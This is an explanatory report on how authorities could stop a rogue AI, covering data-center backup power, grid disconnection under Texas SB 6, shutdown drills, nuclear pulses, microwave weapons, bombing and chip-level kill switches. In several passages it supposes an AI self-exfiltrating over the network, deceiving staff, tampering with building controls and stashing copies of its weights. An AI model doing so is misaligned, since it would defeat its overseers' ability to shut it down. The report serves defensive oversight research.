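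Once a data center is running on generators, how long it can continue depends on fuel. The Uptime Institute, whose four-tier rating system is an international standard for data centers, requires enough fuel on site to run the generators at full load for at least 12 hours, Mission Critical Magazine reports. A site that turned off three quarters of its equipment could make the same fuel last roughly two days. For the two highest tiers, the standard also requires generators that have no limit on consecutive hours of operation, according to Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013). Such a site can keep running as long as fuel trucks arrive and nothing breaks. Certification is voluntary, so a particular AI site may store more or less than 12 hours of fuel.

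A very large site running on diesel would need frequent fuel deliveries. A big diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data center would use about 27,000 liters an hour and need a full tanker truck about every 75 minutes. Running Amazon's 1,037-megawatt site in Indiana entirely on diesel would require a truck about every seven minutes. Authorities who couldn't get into a data center could probably still stop it within a day or so by disconnecting it from the grid and turning back its fuel deliveries.

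A shutdown that takes a day is too slow for some emergencies. In 12 hours on generator power, an AI the size of Kimi K3 could send out four copies of itself at one gigabit per second, unless somebody also cut the site's network connections.

### Sites with their own power plants, and sites with no backup

Some AI data centers barely need the grid. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that developers often build next to power plants, or build their own gas-fired plants, to save on transmission costs and secure a dedicated supply. A gas plant gets its fuel through a pipeline, so it has no 12-hour limit. To stop the site, somebody would have to shut down the plant or cut off its gas.

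In Texas, a site with no grid connection generally falls outside the grid operator's connection process, according to the American Public Power Association, though it may still have to register with the state's utility commission. The grid operator could not cut power to such a site. Inside Climate News gives no total for sites with their own plants, so it is unclear how much AI computing could run indefinitely without the grid.

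By contrast, the accelerators at Microsoft's AI site in Atlanta have neither on-site generators nor a UPS, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Losing grid power would probably stop these chips almost immediately. Microsoft chose a location with very reliable grid power and expects the site to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year. It says this costs as much as 99.9% availability normally does, which allows almost nine hours.

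This choice makes sense for training. Developers regularly save a model's progress during a training run, so a power cut loses some work but doesn't interrupt service to customers. If other companies make the same choice, cutting grid power could become an effective way to stop the largest training sites. But so far this is one site belonging to one company. Microsoft describes only the accelerators' power supply, and the storage that holds a model's weights may well have backup power.

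### The Virginia events

Since 2024, three grid disturbances in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers, have shown how data centers respond when grid power falters. The largest was also the biggest event of its kind that PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., had ever seen. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a transmission line failed and data centers across the area disconnected themselves from the grid. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in about a minute, as roughly 3,800 megawatts of data center load, about a third of New York City's peak demand, moved to backup power.

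Customers moved the load back to the grid within 30 minutes, according to preliminary findings by Dominion, the local utility. The findings accompany Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a presentation by a PJM engineering manager. Dominion puts the maximum load of the two main clusters at 4,248 megawatts in Loudoun County and 2,186 megawatts in Prince William County. The load that left the grid equaled about 60% of their combined maximum, although some of it may have come from data centers elsewhere in the area.

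The two earlier events, on July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025, each involved about 1,500 megawatts. The first is better evidence of how long data centers can run without grid power. NERC found that data centers accounted for all of the lost load and that their own controls had moved them to backup power, without any utility equipment cutting them off. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours, partly because some sites remain on backup until staff switch them back by hand.

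Losing grid power apparently did not stop the computing. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services and was writing in a personal capacity, describes what happens inside a data center during this kind of switch to backup power. The batteries take the load, the generators get a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction."

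The grid operators measured electricity use, not computing, so they can't rule out that some servers failed. But the owners told NERC that their load moved to backup systems in 2024, and those systems are designed to keep servers running. A more serious limitation is that the rest of the region still had power. Roads, phones and fuel depots worked, and the data centers could return to the grid whenever they were ready. They might do much worse in a week-long blackout. Many of these sites also do ordinary cloud computing, so their record may not apply to AI sites built like Microsoft's in Atlanta.

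### Side effects on the grid

A grid has to balance supply and demand from one second to the next. When thousands of megawatts of demand disappear, power plants produce too much, and frequency and voltage rise for everyone on the grid. In July 2026 the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, reached 60.092 hertz, compared with 60.047 in 2024. When the first data centers disconnected in July, the voltage rose, which caused more to disconnect.

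PJM quickly ordered power plants to produce less and recovered within nine minutes, while federal standards allow 30. It reported no significant effect on reliability. Savalia cites a NERC report of two cases in 2025 in which data centers took more than 1,000 megawatts of demand off a grid by themselves, and many more above 100 megawatts. NERC expects such events to get bigger as data centers grow and cluster together, and thinks they could begin to threaten the grid's stability.

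An emergency shutdown of AI could cause the same problem. An order that made many large sites drop off the grid at once could disturb the supply to hospitals and homes. One site should be manageable on a grid as big as PJM's, because the largest on Epoch AI's list uses less power than Virginia lost in 2024. Together, the sites on that list could draw about five times as much as Virginia lost in July, though they are spread over many separate grids. Shutting them down in groups, after warning the grid operators, would give power plants time to adjust. The operators would also have to control the restart, since NERC warns that large loads returning at once can also cause trouble.

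On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable reliability standards for data centers by December 31, 2026. Wharton expects these to cover the conditions for connecting a site and the technical data planners need. Requirements for "ride-through" (staying connected during a brief disturbance) should follow in 2027. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards in March 2027, according to Henry in *Large Load Risk*. NERC hasn't settled which sites must register. Wharton's presentation gives a draft threshold of 50 megawatts, while Savalia gives one of 20 megawatts. Texas has moved faster, and its ride-through rules took effect in August, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*.

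These standards are meant to keep data centers on the grid, and they don't require any site to be able to shut down. They could still help in an AI emergency, because grid operators would have a register of large sites and the company that runs each one, so an official trying to stop an AI would know whom to call. Operators would also have some information about how each site behaves when it loses power.

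### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires utilities to prepare to disconnect large data centers. The provision, which the press soon called a "kill switch," was meant to protect the grid. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that it could prevent a repeat of Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when millions of homes lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running.

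The state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has a role in each of the three measures that the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* provides for reducing demand:

| Measure | Which loads | Who can use it, and when | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced disconnection | Customers on high-voltage transmission lines that connected after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial customers and gas facilities | The utility, when a power shortage forces it to cut off customers | Give up grid power |
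| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts with backup generators for at least half their demand | ERCOT, through the utility, after using nearly all its other market tools | Start its generators or use less power |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers that use at least 75 megawatts | ERCOT, with at least 24 hours' notice of an expected emergency | Stay at reduced demand until the emergency ends |

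Press accounts confuse these measures. Utility Dive applies the 75-megawatt threshold to forced disconnection, but that clause of the law has no size limit of its own. Inside Climate News suggests that ERCOT must give 24 hours' notice before turning off a data center's grid power, but the law requires that notice only for the paid program. A shutoff that required a day's notice would be nearly useless in an AI emergency.

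A site told to leave the grid may keep computing. The backup order lets the customer choose between starting its generators and using less power. After a forced disconnection, nothing in the law forbids the site to run on its own generators, though a strict air permit might, since the law doesn't override pollution limits. Chris Crosby, who runs the data center builder Compass, told Inside Climate News that the law deals with emergencies that may last a few hours a year. A site with 12 hours of fuel could get through one of those without shutting down any servers.

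Texas's SB 6 may make data centers harder to stop, because a company has little reason to turn off its chips if it can comply by running on its own gas turbines. The law firm Perkins Coie reports in *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas* that developers are responding to the prospect of being disconnected from the grid with extra power supplies, batteries and on-site generation. They are also installing software that manages how much power the computers use, which could help an operator shut down a site in stages.

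ERCOT also couldn't use these powers just because an AI was dangerous. If a model escaped its developer's control on a day with plenty of electricity, the law's conditions would not be met, and another authority would have to give the order. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would create such an authority but leave the method to the company. Before new sites can join the grid, Texas requires them to have whatever technology the utility needs to disconnect them. It also requires large customers to tell the utility about their backup generators. An official with the right legal power could use both the equipment and the generator information.

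Many details were still unfinished in late 2026. The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted its standards for connecting large sites on September 18 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). It dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to meet their deadlines. Adoption of the paid program was planned for later in 2026.

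In July the commission approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on the condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, suggests that the order could become a template for other sites beside power plants. In August Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited a queue of requests that had reached 474 gigawatts. ERCOT hoped to finish the audit by December, as Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*. Texas utilities can forcibly disconnect only loads connected since the start of 2026, so the pause also delays growth in the number of data centers they could switch off this way.

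### An orderly shutdown or a regional blackout

An operator can stop its own site without cutting power to the homes and businesses around it. Staff would end the AI's programs, move other customers' work elsewhere if there was time, keep the backup generators from starting, and disconnect the servers from the UPS. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, intended for fires, that also disconnects the equipment from the UPS.

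Disconnecting a data center could harm people who depend on it. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main lobbying group, worried that Senate Bill 6 could lead to disconnecting sites that support health care, emergency services and banks. A sudden stop could also damage the hardware. Kavulla argues that operators need warning because their equipment is sensitive and worth billions of dollars. That is a good reason to give notice in a planned program, but if people lost control of an AI, the owner might have to accept the damage.

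If the operator refused to shut the AI down, or if the AI had deceived the staff, a utility could disconnect the line that serves the site without cutting power to its neighbors. The data center would keep running until its backup power ran out. This is slower than a shutdown from inside, but it doesn't require the operator's help.

A regional blackout is a much worse tool, because on the first day it would do more harm to the public than to a well-supplied data center. A government might consider one if it didn't know which buildings held the AI, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse could cause one as a side effect. But large data centers have better backup power than almost anyone else in the region. Most homes have none, and many cell towers have batteries that last only a few hours. Hospitals usually have generators, but they would compete with data centers for diesel, and a water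 system whose pumps lack backup would lose pressure. A blackout would stop desktop computers, which is useful if they hold hidden copies of the AI, but laptops and phones would keep running for a while.

Winter Storm Uri gives some idea of how many people cutting grid power could kill. According to Inside Climate News, millions of Texas households lost power during a freeze that lasted several days, and at least 246 people died. The storm itself caused some of those deaths, so the number overstates the blackout's own death toll. A blackout in mild weather would probably kill fewer people, but one that lasted for weeks could easily kill more, because stocks of fuel, food and medicine would run down. Gruetzemacher's rule ties such restrictions to the damage an AI has already done, so officials would have to wait for a catastrophe before cutting grid power.

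### A drill that includes the backup power

Data center operators regularly test whether their generators start when the grid fails. To find out whether a site can be stopped, they would need to test a full shutdown. The operator of a working AI site would receive an unannounced order to stop every accelerator and shut off the backup power too. The operator would record how long each step took, whether a battery or generator kept any server running, what other services failed, and how the grid responded, then publish the results.

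A harder version of the drill would allow staff to use only manual switches, since a rogue AI might have tampered with the building's control software. Stopping a 100-megawatt site this way in 15 minutes would make the case for switching AI off at the data center much stronger. If the drill took six hours because staff couldn't find the right breaker, the operator would at least learn of the problem before an emergency.

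Nobody appears to have published what share of the world's AI accelerators have no backup power, half a day of diesel, or a gas plant next door. Texas is starting to collect some of this information. The law keeps individual customers' details confidential, but regulators could publish totals. If most large training sites resemble Microsoft's in Atlanta, a utility could stop their chips in seconds by disconnecting the line, and fuel and generators would matter far less.

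## What would an electromagnetic pulse, microwaves or bombs do?

A nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a microwave beam or a bomb might disable a data center's computers without the operator's help, even if the site has backup power. The evidence is clearest for bombs, because Iranian drones put several Amazon data centers out of service in March 2026. Public trials of microwave weapons have mostly been against small drones at short range. The effects of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) are the least certain, because nobody has set off a nuclear weapon high above a country full of modern electronics.

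### The three parts of a nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion far above the ground releases gamma rays, which knock electrons off atoms in the upper air. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, making them give off an extremely short burst of radio energy called E1. A weaker pulse, E2, follows, and then E3, a slow disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that can last for minutes.

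The strengths below come from *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (2019) by Randy Horton, who manages HEMP research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that studies electricity supply. The E1 and E3 strengths are for the worst-affected places on the ground.

| Part | Strength | Resembles | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (fast) | 50,000 volts per meter | A far quicker surge than lightning | Electronics and the cables attached to them |
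| E2 (middle) | 100 volts per meter | A nearby lightning strike | Little, according to EPRI's tests on grid equipment |
| E3 (slow) | Tens of volts per kilometer | A severe solar storm | Long power lines and their transformers |

A wire picks up energy from the pulse like an antenna. The voltage is roughly:

voltage = field strength × length of wire

In an E1 field of 50,000 volts per meter, even one centimeter of wire picks up 500 volts. Vermeer writes that this could permanently damage small electronic parts. For E3, EPRI's final analysis used 35 volts per kilometer, which comes to 7,000 volts along a 200-kilometer power line but only 0.035 volts along a one-meter cable in a server rack. E3 therefore threatens the grid rather than chips. It pushes a slowly changing current through transformers built for alternating current, which can overheat them or collapse the voltage across a whole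 region.

### The 1962 tests

On July 8, 1962, the United States set off a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. At the same moment, some streetlights went out in Honolulu, about 1,400 kilometers away. Some writers on high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) have cited those streetlights as proof of the danger, and others as proof that people exaggerate it.

*Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989), written at Sandia National Laboratories, is the most careful study of the incident. About 30 strings of lights failed, or roughly 300 lamps. This was only about 1% of the streetlights there, but more than the four or so strings that a severe storm typically knocked out. Only fuses failed, and no bulbs broke. The fuses were small lead disks that crews could often file down and put back.

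Vittitoe calculated the voltage that the pulse would have produced in one string that failed, a loop of wire 914 meters long. The wire lay at an angle that let the voltage build up as the pulse swept along it. The calculated voltage was right at the threshold for blowing the fuse, which would explain why some strings failed and others didn't. Vittitoe concluded that the pulse did cause the failures.

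The test also set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone company's microwave link, according to Futurescience's *EMP History*. The American Physical Society (APS) reports that radiation from the explosion damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit.

The Soviet Union ran its own high-altitude tests over Kazakhstan that autumn. Russian scientists reported in the 1990s that one test disabled an overhead telephone line about 570 kilometers long by blowing its fuses and surge protectors. The tests reportedly also started a fire at a power station and made an underground power cable fail, but the public evidence for this is weaker.

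Both countries' results fit the theory that long wires are affected most. They are much weaker evidence about computers, because there were few in Honolulu or Kazakhstan in 1962. A modern chip is far more delicate than a lead fuse, but it is usually inside a metal case and a building, which can shield it.

### The EMP Commission's tests

Congress set up a commission in fiscal year 2001 after several experts warned that an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) could cripple the country's infrastructure and armed forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices*. The EMP Commission published a short report in 2004. Most of its test results are in its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008).

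Its engineers put 37 cars and 18 trucks in a simulator and raised the field step by step, up to about 50,000 volts per meter. They stopped testing a vehicle as soon as it behaved abnormally.

| Result with the engine running | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Engine stopped | 3 | 3 |
| Dashboard electronics needed repair | 1 | 0 |
| Minor trouble, such as blinking lights | 25 | 10 |
| No effect | 8 | 5 |

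The three cars stalled at about 30,000 volts per meter or more, and their drivers could have restarted them. One truck needed a tow. The pulse had no effect on vehicles that were switched off.

These results are milder than the popular belief that a pulse would disable every car at once, but they may understate the problem. A car whose dashboard blinked at a low field was not tested at a higher one, so only the 13 vehicles with no symptoms are certain to have completed the test. Futurescience's *EMP Effects on Vehicles* reports that some of the commission's own staff considered its account of the tests quite misleading. The newest vehicle was from 2003, and none had the cameras, sensors and powerful computer that a robotaxi depends on, so the tests are a poor guide to whether a pulse would stop one.

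The commission got more alarming results when it tested four control systems of the kinds that run power plants, substations and pipelines. All four failed at some point, in different ways. One port on a unit might break while another worked normally. One controller showed a switch as on when it was off, and someone would have had to correct this by hand at the site.

Engineers also sent surges down cables into individual devices. Old-fashioned relays without chips withstood every surge. Desktop computers and the terminals that control remote equipment were the easiest to disrupt or damage. The commission calculated that a 200-foot network cable would pick up about seven times the surge of a 25-foot one.

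The engineers usually tested only one or two samples of each device, and their simulator was too small for long cables, so the commission had to use judgment to estimate the effects on a whole country. It concluded that the power system in the exposed region was "virtually certain" to collapse, and warned that some replacement parts normally took up to a year to arrive.

### Why EPRI disagreed

EPRI (2019) reached a milder conclusion after a three-year study with more than 60 American utilities. Its engineers used scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory to model the surges that a pulse would send into grid equipment, then ran lab tests to measure how large a surge the equipment could take. They expected failures where the modeled surge exceeded that limit.

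EPRI's researchers concentrated on digital protective relays, which detect faults on power lines so that breakers can disconnect them. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, a moderately powerful E1 could disrupt or damage about 5% of the relays at the ends of transmission lines across an entire interconnection (a group of regional grids that operate as one machine). A severe E1 could affect about 15%. E3 could black out several states. EPRI did not expect a nationwide blackout or much damage to large transformers, and Horton told Utility Dive that the researchers "did not see the dire consequences" described in other reports.

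EPRI and the commission agree that a pulse would break some of the grid's electronics, but they differ over what would happen next. The commission thought that losing a few percent of relays would be grave, and compared it to a few percent of the cars on a freeway breaking down at once, which can jam the whole road. EPRI thought E1 was unlikely to cause an immediate blackout of a whole interconnection, even if it affected 15% of the relays, but said that the effect of damaged relays on the grid's stability needed more research. NERC had told the commission that no existing model could reliably predict the result of so many failures at once.

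EPRI's study was also narrower than the commission's. It covered only the high-voltage transmission system, leaving out power plants, local distribution lines and customers' equipment. The commission considered all of these, along with telephones, fuel, railways, banks and food. The transmission system might be ready to restart within days but have no working power plants to supply it, or no telephones for its repair crews.

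EPRI also expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, but only if utilities had already installed protection against E1. Its study is therefore better evidence that protection would work than that an unprotected grid would recover quickly.

The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force objected to EPRI's method and conclusions, and its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that policymakers who relied on the study would fail to protect the grid effectively. The task force's 2019 summit drew nearly 200 specialists from the armed forces, government, universities and industry, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). Utilities helped pay for EPRI's research and would bear much of the cost of stronger protection, so its milder findings warrant some caution. The commission had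 less of a financial stake, but its prediction of near-certain collapse depends heavily on expert judgment.

As a rule of thumb, the commission estimated that a sudden loss of 1% of demand could bring down a power system and that a loss above 10% very likely would. In the July 2026 event in Virginia, PJM's grid lost 3.8% of its demand and recovered quickly, but its control equipment was undamaged and it could draw on the much larger interconnection around it. After a pulse, the control equipment might be damaged and the surrounding interconnection might be unable to help.

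### Would the pulse reach the chips?

For an AI shutdown, damage to the grid matters less than what happens inside the data center, which has its own backup power. Walls weaken E1 before it reaches the computers. Engineers measure this shielding in decibels:

field inside = field outside ÷ 10<sup>decibels/20</sup>

A building with metal siding and no windows provides about 20 decibels of shielding, according to Vermeer. That makes the field inside a tenth of the field outside, so 50,000 volts per meter becomes 5,000. Concrete and masonry provide less shielding, but still a significant amount.

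The EMP Commission expected computer equipment like that in a railroad control center to start malfunctioning at 4,000 to 8,000 volts per meter and to be damaged at 8,000 to 16,000. At 5,000 volts per meter, some servers might crash and need a restart, but most would probably survive. Most of the area under a pulse would get less than half the peak field, according to Vermeer. In those places, the field inside a metal-sided data center would be less than 2,500 volts per meter, which is below both ranges.

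Many large data centers are windowless buildings with a lot of metal. Their servers sit in metal cases, and much of the long-distance wiring is optical fiber, which doesn't pick up a surge. Homes, shops and small offices have less protection because they have windows and thinner walls. Traffic lights have only a roadside cabinet, and a traffic light controller malfunctioned at 1,000 to 5,000 volts per meter in the commission's tests. A pulse strong enough to damage well-shielded AI chips would therefore probably do far more damage to the society around them.

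Even if a building's walls block the field, a surge can enter along a copper power cable. In EPRI's tests, relays withstood direct exposure to the pulse better than expected, but they failed at lower voltages than expected when the surge came through a cable. The commission's estimates for computers date from 2008 or earlier, and it had no data on how backup generators and UPS equipment would respond. If the backup power failed along with the grid, the chips would stop without any damage, and staff could restart them after repairing the power supply.

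A long blackout might do more than the pulse to stop the AI. A data center that kept running after the pulse might still stop when its diesel ran out. The commission expected most trucks to survive, but few filling stations had generators for their pumps.

A pulse also would not reliably destroy stored copies of a model. How badly it damages a device depends partly on whether the device is switched on, and a disk in a drawer is off and has no long cables attached to pick up the pulse.

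### Vermeer's four conditions

Vermeer sets four conditions for a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack to be a viable response to a rogue AI. The attack would have to do enough damage to the electronics the AI needs. The United States would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. The attack would have to damage the AI more than it damaged people's ability to survive and fight back. And other nuclear powers would have to refrain from a massive counterattack.

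Vermeer finds that nobody can know in advance how much damage a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would do. The effect depends on each building's walls, each device's design and cables, and the direction the wires run. Simulators can test a relay or a truck but not a city, so only an actual HEMP would show its effect. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, so a government would probably have to use a HEMP to learn whether it worked.

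The number of weapons is a problem because strong fields cover much less ground than weak ones. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75% of the peak field over about 100,000 square kilometers, an area slightly smaller than Kentucky. Covering the contiguous United States this strongly would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take:

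15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

Vermeer calls this an extreme illustration, and fewer explosions would be enough if weaker fields worked. But weaker fields are least likely to work on the buildings that matter most. The explosions also couldn't all happen at once, because the upper atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and Vermeer doesn't know how long that takes.

The third condition would be hard to meet even if the pulse worked. People need refrigerators, water pumps and hospitals, and an AI doesn't. An AI with shielded robots or well-protected backups could recover while its opponents were still trying to restore electricity and communications. The EMP Commission noted that American cities typically had only a few days' food on grocery shelves and depended on trucks to keep bringing more. Even a global catastrophe caused by AI might not justify this much harm,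 unless the attackers were confident that the pulse would end the catastrophe.

Escalation may be the worst problem. A government that saw nuclear missiles launched toward it, or lost power and communications after an explosion overhead, could easily conclude that a nuclear war had begun. Vermeer argues that without credible warning and agreement among countries, the attack would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. Even allies might retaliate. A president could call other leaders first, but they would have to believe within minutes that the missiles were aimed at an AI. That would be especially hard during an AI attack, when they might reasonably suspect the call was fake.

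Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. Better engineering data could do much to clarify only one of them, the damage. Even if a government knew exactly how many servers the pulse would destroy, it would still risk nuclear retaliation.

### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon creates unwanted voltages in the wiring and circuits of whatever its beam hits. A single beam can disable several small machines at once, which makes these weapons attractive to armies facing groups of cheap drones.

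The British Ministry of Defence announced in April 2025 that soldiers had used a truck-mounted radio-frequency weapon to bring down two groups of drones in one engagement. Across all its trials, the weapon had defeated more than 100 drones. The ministry said the weapon has a range of up to one kilometer and costs about 10 pence a shot. In August 2025, the American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas weapon at Camp Atterbury in Indiana. The company said the weapon defeated all 61 drones, including 49 at once.

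These numbers come from a ministry and a company promoting the weapons, and from planned trials, which are easier than combat. The targets were also small machines flying in the open, and a server inside a metal-sided building is much better protected.

A microwave weapon has a short range partly because its beam spreads out as it travels. Doubling the distance cuts the power reaching each square meter to about a quarter. A weapon that could reach everything within one kilometer would cover about 3.1 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States, which is about 8 million square kilometers, would take more than 2.5 million weapons. The real number would be higher because a beam points in only one direction at a time.

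Microwave weapons could be useful against a few dangerous drones or robots in a known place. They make less sense against a data center, because a crew that can bring a truck within a kilometer of the building can probably also disconnect its power line.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran's attacks on Amazon in March 2026 are the best evidence of how physical strikes affect a large cloud company. Reuters called the strike in the United Arab Emirates the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data center, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

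Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers or groups of data centers, so that if one fails, the others can take over. On March 1, objects struck a data center in one of the three UAE zones, causing sparks and fire. About 60 AWS services in the region were down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly hit two data centers in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain. According to Fortune (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

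| Location | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, first zone | Running, with some indirect problems | No permanent loss reported |
| UAE, second zone | Significantly impaired after the fire | Data stored only there is unrecoverable |
| UAE, third zone | Significantly impaired | Recovery work continuing |
| Bahrain | One site damaged, then a second disruption later in the month | Region offline, and data stored only there is unrecoverable |

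The March entries for the UAE come from an AWS status report in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) covers the second disruption in Bahrain. Amazon did not confirm whether a drone had damaged its buildings in that disruption. The September entries come from Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) and InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

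The strikes overwhelmed backup plans that would have coped with an ordinary fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that many customers had counted on a second zone in the same region, but in the UAE two of the three zones failed together. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*. The same article notes that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected it.

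Haranas quotes Amazon as saying in September that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. After six months, the company was still replacing equipment and promised an update on restoring service "in the coming months."

Bombing can therefore keep a data center off for far longer than a power cut, and it can destroy files as well as stop programs. But a bank's software could restart in another region from a backup, and an AI model could restart there from a copy of its weights. An AI that had prepared copies in advance might even move faster than the bank did, though it would still need suitable chips at its new location. Justin Copie, chief executive of the technology company Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that computing capacity for AI was scarce, so there might not be enough available at short notice for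 a very large model.

Amazon has not said how many AI accelerators the strikes disabled, and nobody was trying to eliminate an AI. The attacks involved only a few sites in two countries, while Epoch AI's list of large AI data centers has 96. A government wouldn't normally need to bomb data centers on its own territory, because it could send police and engineers instead. Bombing those in another country would be an act of war, which is the main danger in the plan for mutual assured AI malfunction.

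Data centers may also become harder to bomb. The UAE is considering putting them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Soil and concrete would also weaken E1. Building underground would protect ordinary services in wartime but make it harder for outsiders to stop a dangerous AI by force.

Accidental fires have had similar results. A fire in Strasbourg in March 2021 destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centers and took millions of websites offline. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon led officials to shut down 647 public systems. The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. Kimi K3's weights would take up less than 0.2% of that space, so an AI company, or an AI acting on its own, could much more easily keep a spare copy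 elsewhere.

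## Would chip-level controls hold, and how soon could they exist?

As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured either of the two leading designs for an off switch inside an AI chip (embedded security blocks and the guarantee processor), according to Ansari. They could not stop much until they were in production and built into most of the world's accelerators, and some owners would try to disable them.

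### How ready the designs are

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or product. Engineers could build a "near-term" mechanism without fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept, with no clear way to build it. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

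| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Location checks by tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation with today's commercial security features | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that could withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Licensing through laws and company reports | Currently deployable |
| Licensing that the chip itself enforces | Requires R&D |
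| Embedded off switches | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account and inspectors can already visit a data center, so Ansari rates both measures as currently deployable. But both depend on a cooperative company or government. Every mechanism that would stop a chip whose location is unknown still requires R&D.

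Attestation has two ratings because Nvidia designed the H100's security features for customers who share a cloud, not for a regulator who distrusts the chip's owner. Ansari, citing a 2025 report, adds that these features did not yet cover work spread across several accelerators, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. A single copy of Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s, so attestation limited to one chip at a time would be little use for the largest models.

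Ansari's ratings are one researcher's reading of public documents, and secret work at chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also gave controls inside chips a low readiness rating, but Ansari cites their paper, so the two assessments are not independent.

In the most widely cited timeline, the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chip-level controls, and that wide deployment would take about 4 more years. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread five and a half to eight years later, between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

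Ansari thinks that could be too late. Governments can impose a switch on the world's AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, new factories in countries such as China and better methods of training AI across scattered computers erode this leverage by about 2032. In the optimistic scenario, it lasts until about 2036. Both dates are rough guesses, but they leave little time even if development starts soon.

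### Working prototypes

In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), Princeton undergraduate Forzani added a small off switch to two small graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch is written in chip-design code, from which manufacturers make circuits. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends the switch a signed-and-sealed 64-byte message. The switch checks that the message is genuine and that nobody has used it before, then disables or slows the processor. No software on the machine can turn the switch off.

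In Forzani's tests, the switch accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. The check took about 1,376 clock cycles, which would be less than a millionth of a second at an H100's usual speed. The circuit took up less than one millionth of the processor's area, roughly as much as one of Petrie's security blocks would occupy on an H100.

These results suggest that the circuit adds little overhead and works quickly. They don't show that it would survive an attack by someone with physical access to the chip, because there was no manufactured chip to attack. Forzani's switch also relies on a stop signal, so it would be more useful to a company that wants to stop an AI on its own servers than to a regulator looking for smuggled chips.

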